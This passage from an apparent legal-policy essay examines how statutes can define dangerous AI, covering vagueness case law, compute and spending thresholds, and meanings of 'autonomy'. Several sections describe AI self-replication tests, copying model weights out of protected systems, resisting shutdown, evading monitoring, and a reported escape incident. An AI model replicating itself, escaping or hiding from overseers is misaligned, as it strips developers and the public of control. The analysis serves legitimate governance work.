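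*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the ruling. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, faced deportation because of two burglary convictions. The Court struck down the definition of a "crime of violence" that the immigration statute relied on, which required a "substantial risk" of physical force, again judged by the ordinary case of the crime. Deportation is formally civil, but five justices refused to apply a laxer vagueness test, so a drafter can't avoid the stricter test by calling a severe penalty civil.

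Neither case held that the word "risk" is too vague to use in a law. In *Johnson*, the Court expressly left alone the many laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government tried to save a similar clause by having juries look at the actual facts. The Court accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem but held that the statute's wording didn't permit it.

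A statute might forbid the release of a model that "could cause catastrophic harm". The best reason to think it would avoid the defect that invalidated the clause in *Johnson* is that a prosecutor must point to an actual model. The court can then hear how that model performed and doesn't have to imagine the ordinary model.

I think this only partly works. A ban on release applies before any harm has happened, so the court must still imagine who will use the model, with which tools, and whether they will get past its safeguards. If the statute doesn't specify these things, the judge has to imagine an ordinary deployment, which is uncomfortably like imagining an ordinary burglary. "Could" also sets no minimum probability, and almost any capable model could contribute to a catastrophe if a one-in-a-billion chance counts.

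Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The drafter can require that the model be assessed with the tools its developer supplies or can reasonably foresee, and can replace "could" with "substantial risk" or, as in California's SB 53, a "foreseeable and material risk". The standard would still be imprecise, but it would apply to a real system, which *Johnson* allows.

### What happened when chemists changed the molecule

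Drug law offers the closest precedent for defining a danger that keeps changing form. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists chemicals in schedules, and dealing in a listed chemical without authorisation is a crime. This is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and for heroin or cocaine it is among the clearest in criminal law.

The list was also easy to evade. Around 1979, underground chemists in California began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, a modified form of the painkiller fentanyl. The drug was lethal in tiny doses and wasn't on the list. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added it in 1981, and other variants followed. In 1984 Congress let the DEA add drugs to the list temporarily in an emergency, but the agency still had to identify each new molecule before banning it, and by then people had been taking the drug for months.

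In 1986 the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act added a general standard to the lists of controlled drugs. Under the Act, a substance intended for human consumption counts as controlled if it is an analogue. Most courts require both that its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the top two schedules and that either it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system or the seller represents or intends that it does.

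Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado heard experts disagree about whether the drug AET was similar enough to two listed hallucinogens. It held the Analogue Act too vague to apply to AET, reasoning that defendants could hardly know the answer if scientists didn't. Appeals courts have generally upheld the Act in other cases, partly because prosecutors must prove the defendant's state of mind.

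*McFadden v. United States* (2015) settled what that state of mind is. Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", stimulant powders in packets that carried the words "not for human consumption". He argued that he hadn't known the powders were analogues. The Supreme Court held that the government could prove knowledge in either of two ways:

- The defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what the substance was.
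- The defendant knew which substance it was and knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that the law controlled it.

The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that it was enough for McFadden to have intended people to consume the powders. It also rejected an argument that the Act needed a still narrower reading to avoid vagueness, since the knowledge requirement already reduced that problem. It decided *Johnson* eight days later. The Analogue Act has lasted while the clause in *Johnson* did not, probably in large part because the Act ties its uncertain phrase to a listed drug and an actual powder.

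Congress has since gone back towards rules for fentanyl-related substances. In 2018 the DEA temporarily banned them as a class, which it defined by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to the class without deciding what "substantially similar" means. But writing that definition took decades of experience with fentanyl variants, and nobody has comparable experience with dangerous AI models.

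An AI statute could copy the Analogue Act by naming reference models or tasks and covering any system with "substantially similar" capabilities. I expect this phrase to work better than "highly autonomous" because it gives the court something to compare with. The drafter should define similarity by what systems can do rather than by their structure, because models with the same architecture can have very different capabilities, which testers can compare by giving them the same tasks.

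*McFadden*'s second kind of knowledge would work well for AI. A developer who knows that its model does a month of engineering work unaided couldn't escape liability by saying that it hadn't thought of this as "autonomy". But a developer who never tests the model may not know its features, so a knowledge requirement will reward companies for not testing unless the law also requires them to test.

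### Legal certainty in Europe

EU law reaches a similar result through the principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to tell what their rights and duties are. The principle is stricter where a law imposes penalties. In practice, it leaves lawmakers considerable discretion.

In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that penalised ships' crews and owners for pollution caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive didn't define. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive, reasoning that national legal systems already recognised negligence and that serious negligence meant a patent breach of a duty of care. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). It is not an EU institution, but EU courts follow its reasoning closely. A supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French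 courts treated as medicines. The definition of a medicine was general, and French courts had disagreed about which products it covered, but the human rights court held that a professional with legal advice should have seen the risk of prosecution.

Providers of large AI models are professionals with good lawyers, so a challenge to the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" on this ground looks difficult. The reasoning in *Intertanko* wouldn't fully apply, though, because "capabilities of long-horizon planning" has no case law behind it, while "serious negligence" had centuries of it. A drafter who wants to rely on *Intertanko* should use established legal terms where they exist and define technical terms that have no legal history.

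### An agency's reading no longer settles the matter

Drafters who leave a technical term for an expert agency to explain can no longer rely on American courts to accept the agency's reading. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

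Herring fishermen brought the case to challenge a federal rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats. The Court held that judges must use independent judgement about what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's reading, especially when it draws on the agency's expertise, but they can't defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave an example close to the problem of defining AI capabilities. A federal statute regulates "proteins" as biological products, and Kagan thought that the Food and Drug Administration, rather than a judge, should decide how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a protein. At the oral argument, she had raised AI as a subject on which Congress would inevitably leave gaps.

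Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. Courts also defer more to an agency's factual findings than to its legal readings. For example, whether a model worked for a day without help is a question of fact, but whether that makes it "autonomous" under the statute is a question of law. Congress therefore has a reason to define a capability in the statute, or clearly authorize an agency to define it, and leave the testing to experts. The decision concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't determine how California or New York courts treat their own state's regulators.

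Prosecutors could never rely much on an agency's interpretation of a criminal statute. The Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws. If a criminal statute remains seriously ambiguous after a court has tried every other way to interpret it, the rule of lenity requires the court to read it in the defendant's favor.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

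Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a capability definition that carries severe penalties. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent systems. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face "the corporate death penalty".

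The summary defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

"Match" is a surprising word here because people usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems well beyond human ability, and call a system that equals it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could use his statement as strong evidence that Astra meets the definition.

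The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate, with a definition that seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), likewise uses "exceeds" rather than "match or exceed".

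Changing the verb excludes systems that are only as good as people, but it doesn't specify which people. A model may beat the average adult at contract law and still lose to every specialist. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" adds less precision than it seems to, because "most" requires a count of all domains, and the result depends on whether mathematics counts as one domain or fifty.

Courts have applied language similar to "can easily be modified." Federal gun law covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a rule applying that law to some home-assembly kits. The Court noted that a novice had built a working pistol from one kit in 21 minutes. The case concerned the agency's authority rather than vagueness, but it shows judges measuring ease by time, tools and skill. An AI statute could define ease in the same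 terms. Without such a definition, the phrase is hard to apply, because fine-tuning that costs $1 million, or 1% of a $100 million training run, is easy for a large company and out of reach for most other people.

The introduced bill also bans systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is probably the more important definition in practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives others, including the capacity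 to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' own September press release supports the objection, since it described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which match listed traits. People could dispute whether a given speed-up is "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

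Some supporters of AI regulation also think the proposal goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) supported a federal AI agency and was open to a pause lasting years, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

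The sponsors argue for a broad law on the grounds that current systems are already out of control. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites OpenAI's escape incident in July, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. A law that covered only released products would not have covered it. The announcement also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar told reporters that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

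I think the strongest argument for banning precursors is that a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists may come too late for anyone to enforce. Lawmakers who believe this have to set the threshold early, which will inevitably cover some systems that would never have led to disaster.

The objection that the bill covers existing models is about breadth, which is a different defect from vagueness. If Congress clearly banned every model above a stated size, developers would know exactly which models were banned. Sanders and Casar think existing models are dangerous, so they may intend the bill to cover them.

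But the rest of the bill makes that reading hard to defend. As Stan explains, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, and companies could then get charters to build them. If every such system has a forbidden trait, the department will have almost nothing to charter. If some don't, the bill needs a line between lawful and criminal advanced AI, and "could lead to" doesn't provide one. The department could try to define that line by interpretation, but after *Loper Bright* a court wouldn't have to agree, and in a prosecution it would owe the department's interpretation even less deference.

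"Could lead to" is also more speculative than "could cause catastrophic harm", because a court would have to imagine what later researchers might build from a trait rather than what the model at issue might do. The six listed traits help only if the list is complete, since a prosecutor would then have to prove one of them and the speculative phrase would hardly matter. If they are just examples, a developer could go to prison over a trait that isn't on the list, and a court would have good reason to apply *Johnson*.

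The state of mind a law requires also matters. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so this standard gives honest developers some protection, but less than the knowledge requirement in *McFadden*. A researcher might know there is a 10% chance that a court would call a model a precursor, and be able to reduce that chance only by stopping work.

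I suspect a court would uphold a prosecution over a system that clearly had a listed trait, but would reject one based only on the phrase "could lead to". If so, the largest developers would have the weakest vagueness defence because their models are the clearest cases, while smaller companies and universities would face most of the uncertainty.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027. Its wording may well return in a later bill. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the current bill.

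The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence, which Congress Docket summarises as including superhuman cognitive performance, is no clearer, but it only helps to direct testing. The sponsors of a ban could similarly separate the consequences within one statute. They could use broad wording to set which systems need a licence, and reserve prison for people who knowingly keep running a system after the department has told them in writing that the ban covers it.

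## Using compute or spending in place of capability

A legislature can avoid most of these disputes by basing duties on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, or how much it spends on research, instead of defining a capability. Legislators who do this hope that the dangerous models will fall above the threshold. The EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all use a compute threshold for at least some of their duties.

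### Counting the operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. To process one token of training text, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations for each, so for a whole training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

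A regulator can check the answer by calculating the number of operations from the hardware. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is close to the first figure.

A compute threshold is attractive to anyone drafting a law with heavy penalties. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so it knows whether the law will apply. A judge can decide the case from invoices, electricity bills and training logs, without hearing evidence about what autonomy is.

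There is also a technical reason to expect training compute to track danger. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that training compute correlates strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". The correlation comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's inputs and its performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that these laws let regulators predict roughly how large an advance a new model will be and prepare for it. The CSET report adds that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

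### What counts as training

The arithmetic is precise only after someone has decided what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise several questions that a statute would have to answer:

- Does the total include the compute that generated synthetic training data?
- If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
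- Does an experimental technique count if it didn't improve the model?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture, does the law cover a smaller model built on it?

Whether a law applies to a model can depend on which training stages count toward the compute threshold. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, most people assumed that about 99% of the compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of later stages at 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining and later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model then crosses a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold only if the later stages count. SB 53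 counts them, but another state could set the same threshold without counting them.

A numerical threshold settles how much compute is enough, but it leaves unclear what counts as "training". The hardest case is a model that keeps learning after release. Counting every operation after release would eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold, while counting none would exempt a model that learned its dangerous skills in use.

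### Strong models below the line

The clearest evidence against a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, so a rule that also counted those stages wouldn't put the models over the threshold.

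If a statute's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it doesn't cover most of a leading developer's models for the year. SB 53 is a little better, because one model above that threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and the company must then have a safety framework. But the framework has to cover only models above the threshold, and a developer that never trained one would not need a framework, however large its revenue.

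Even if the statement is true, the line could still cover the most dangerous models. In a reply in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement was only about "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. A legislature that cares only about the best model of the day might therefore still catch it with this line, but the line is more likely to miss some of the models able to help with a cyberattack.

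Since June, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers, according to posts by co-founder Sam McCandlish described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although SB 53's requirement of death or injury would probably have excluded it anyway.

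The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to verify. Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates of Claude's compute were too high, which made the law look broader than it was. A regulator with access to the logs can check the figure easily, but journalists and rival companies mostly can't.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

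A better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and modelled the capability *C* of a model trained with *F* operations as:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* represents the effect of extra compute, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, while *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

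If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls 36-fold in two years. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would then take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, as Anthropic proposes, would offset only about 15 months of this decline.

The table shows how much compute would match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model at three different rates.

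| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | Total drift in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 36-fold |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 81-fold |

The figure of 36 is too uncertain to put into a statute. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for only three families of models, all from Meta, and their yearly estimates ranged from no gain to 50-fold. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest scores, the central estimate was nine.

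They also assumed that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help much more at large scale. If so, a developer with a thirty-sixth of the compute might not get the full benefit, and the line would drift more slowly than the table suggests.

Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict code they haven't seen. The logarithm of that error measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extra compute could explain part of the change, so algorithms aren't necessarily improving seven times faster, but a drafter shouldn't assume that the rate from 2025 still holds.

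A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross 10<sup>26</sup> operations with models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the sponsors of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, responded to this criticism by adding a condition that training must cost at least $100 million. That condition excludes cheap models, but it makes the rule more likely to miss capable ones, because an efficient developer can now escape by staying below either the cost or the compute threshold.

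A regulator could keep adjusting the compute threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU Commission may amend its thresholds to reflect better algorithms and hardware, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. But on the central estimate, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year to hold capability constant. Each cut would cover smaller developers, gradually removing the exemption for small companies that was one of the main attractions of using compute.

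### Measuring pretraining loss instead

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It reflects better algorithms as well as extra compute, so a threshold based on loss would avoid much of the drift that compute thresholds undergo as algorithms improve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can better understand and monitor their models.

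Loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Kaplan points out that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A legal limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

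### A line based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than particular models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for a spending threshold. The law would cover a company that spends billions on research whether its latest model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10<sup>27</sup>, and nobody would have to decide whether to count a crashed run twice. A spending threshold also works better than SB 53's revenue test for a laboratory that does a lot of research but has little to sell.

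Some of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that lets a foreign government build its own powerful model, or might run hundreds of small models that work together. A law that covers the whole company can address both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a safe product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm.

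They also object that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would discourage developers from testing, much as a knowledge requirement does. A spending threshold avoids this because the law already covers the company when it starts testing.

Unlike the $1 billion figure, the definition of covered research is vague and depends on capability. It includes work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The vagueness hardly matters for a company whose whole business is frontier AI, but a large technology company could argue that much of its research budget goes to narrower systems.

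A more serious problem is that a small company could develop a dangerous model. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. Efficiency gains make this more likely. If research costs fell as fast as the central estimate for training compute, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years. They probably won't fall that fast, since research budgets also cover staff and failed experiments. But efficiency gains still increase the capability developers can reach below a fixed spending threshold, as they do with a compute threshold.

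Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the law is meant to monitor those companies. If it is meant to control a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, a list of leading companies becomes less useful once others can reproduce last year's results. California may move away from size thresholds for some duties. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow".

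A regulator also can't use a developer's spending to identify which model to stop. A large developer may release both a harmless translation model and a dangerous agent, so a spending threshold suits duties such as security, reporting and testing much better than a ban on release.

### Compute first, then a capability test

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available initial filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. In a law built this way, crossing the compute threshold triggers a notice and a set of tests, and the heavier duties depend on the test results.

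The line can be low if crossing it triggers only compulsory testing, because a developer with a harmless model then loses only the cost of the tests. Compulsory testing also answers much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about incentives, since a developer above the line can't avoid the heavier duties by not testing.

If a law tests only models above a compute threshold, it misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold as well as those the tests fail to recognise. Suppose ten dangerous models appear in a year, eight of them exceed the threshold, and the tests recognise 90% of the dangerous models they are used on. The law then catches about seven, and better tests could raise that to eight at most. A lower threshold that covers all ten would let the law catch nine, but the regulator may have to review 100 models instead of 20.

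A drafter can reduce this problem by making the law apply when any one of several conditions is met: compute above a threshold, spending above a threshold, or designation by a regulator who has other evidence of danger. The EU already combines a compute presumption with designation. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of scale, including $500 million in annual AI research spending and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and adds a separate "Frontier Capability Requirement". The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, describes an initiative of this kind in which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. Because a company must meet both the scale and capability conditions, a small developer with a dangerous model would still fall outside the law.

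The second stage may also never happen. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, as one example of how government has defined the most advanced AI systems. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their performance at dangerous tasks, and told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the temporary threshold was never replaced.

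A legislature can prevent this by setting the regulator a deadline for the capability test and specifying what happens if the regulator misses it. The statute must also define which dangerous capabilities to test for, because a compute threshold only reduces the number of models to assess.

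## Wording a definition of autonomy

With a compute threshold, a regulator knows which models to examine but not what to look for. A statute that answers "autonomy" doesn't help much, because people use the word for four different things:

1. Permission to act without a person approving each step
2. Ability to finish work without human help
3. Ability to acquire resources, such as money and computing power, and to run copies of itself
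4. Ability to escape the controls that its developer or user has placed on it

"Autonomous" can refer to a system's permission to act on its own or to its ability to work unaided, replicate itself or escape. A program that pays a company's bills overnight has the permission but almost none of the ability, while a frontier model locked in a test environment may have all three abilities and almost no permission. If the drafter writes only "autonomous", a court has to choose between these meanings, and the right legal duty depends on the choice. If the word means permission, the law needs rules about how people deploy the system. The ability to work unaided is a reason for testing and monitoring, while replication and escape are mainly security problems.

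### Levels of permission

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang rank agents by the role left for the user. At the lowest of their five levels, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. At the next four levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only watch and press a stop button. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

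This scale suits rules about products. For example, a health regulator could require a human approver for every agent that orders medicines. But the scale is a bad trigger for duties about dangerous capabilities, because adding an approval button would lower a model's level, and anyone who steals the model can remove the button.

### Tests of replication

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomy in the third sense. Letting a model copy itself across the real internet would be reckless, so the institute split the process into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's parameters out of a protected system, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families.

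The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks, when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Models could rent cloud servers and copy parameters out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success rates on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, and much stronger models have come out since.

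A model can pass each stage of a replication test more often than not and still usually fail to complete the whole chain. If it succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6<sup>4</sup>). A model that can retry a failed stage will do much better, and a single success may be enough to do lasting damage. A clause on replication should therefore specify whether a model must complete the whole chain in one test or only pass each stage separately, and how many attempts it gets.

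### What the leading texts mean by the word

The EU's Code of Practice separates all four senses of autonomy. It leaves permission out of its list of capabilities and has separate entries for operating autonomously, self-replication and evading human oversight. SB 53 mostly describes conduct, such as a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, split up what had been a single category called "Model Autonomy". It defines "Long-range Autonomy" as the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions" sufficient for a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". This is the second sense of autonomy, and the definition usefully sets how much unaided work is enough according to the harm it could cause.

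The same framework defines "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies only if the model can do this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as cybersecurity. A model that spreads by hacking, which seems the most likely way, would therefore fall outside the definition, although the cybersecurity rules might still cover it.

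OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to satisfy laws such as SB 53. Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods and hides so well that monitoring can't reliably detect it. The description requires all three abilities, so a model that could run a business for a year while hiding nothing would meet only part of it, and it isn't clear which tier that model would belong to.

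| Text | Wording | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Level of autonomy, as one criterion for designating a model | Unclear |
| Code of Practice | "Capabilities to operate autonomously" | Ability to work unaided |
| Code of Practice | "Level of human oversight" | Permission |
| SB 53 | Listed conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Unsupervised conduct, whether or not permitted |
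| SB 53 | Evading the control of the developer or user | Escape, as conduct |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Long-range Autonomy" | Ability to work unaided |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" | Replication, with some escape |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Top tier for loss of control | Ability to work unaided and ability to escape, together |

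When OpenAI split the old category, it moved long-range autonomy and replication from its "Tracked Categories", which it measures for every covered release, to its "Research Categories", which it promises to study further. It said the threat models were not mature enough. One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, worried that the new approach would postpone dealing with dangers until too late. Less than a year later, OpenAI relied on a judgement about long-range autonomy to decide which safeguards a new model needed.

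### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, on 5 February 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's framework sets out each threshold in a row of a table. The row for High cybersecurity describes two risks. One is that attackers will be able to do more. The other is that, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect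 against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, rather than a person misusing it. The words about long-range autonomy don't appear in that column.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. There it wrote that the "intended meaning" was to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

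Almost everything depended on the clause's wording because OpenAI conceded much of the rest. OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes. If the clause applied, OpenAI would have had great difficulty showing that it had complied.

OpenAI's reading has support in the document. Under the framework, staff are to identify how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. Misuse safeguards deal with attackers, so the misalignment safeguards were presumably meant for the second risk, which arises only with long-range autonomy. The column containing the word "require" is also headed "guidelines", a weaker term.

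The case against reading the cybersecurity clause as dependent on long-range autonomy is stronger. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so this one could have been written there too. A separate table calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity clause also depends on long-range autonomy, it adds little to that table, and courts usually avoid a reading that leaves a clause without effect.

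OpenAI avoided the safeguard requirement by arguing that the model lacked autonomy. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to make this argument as part of meeting the requirement.

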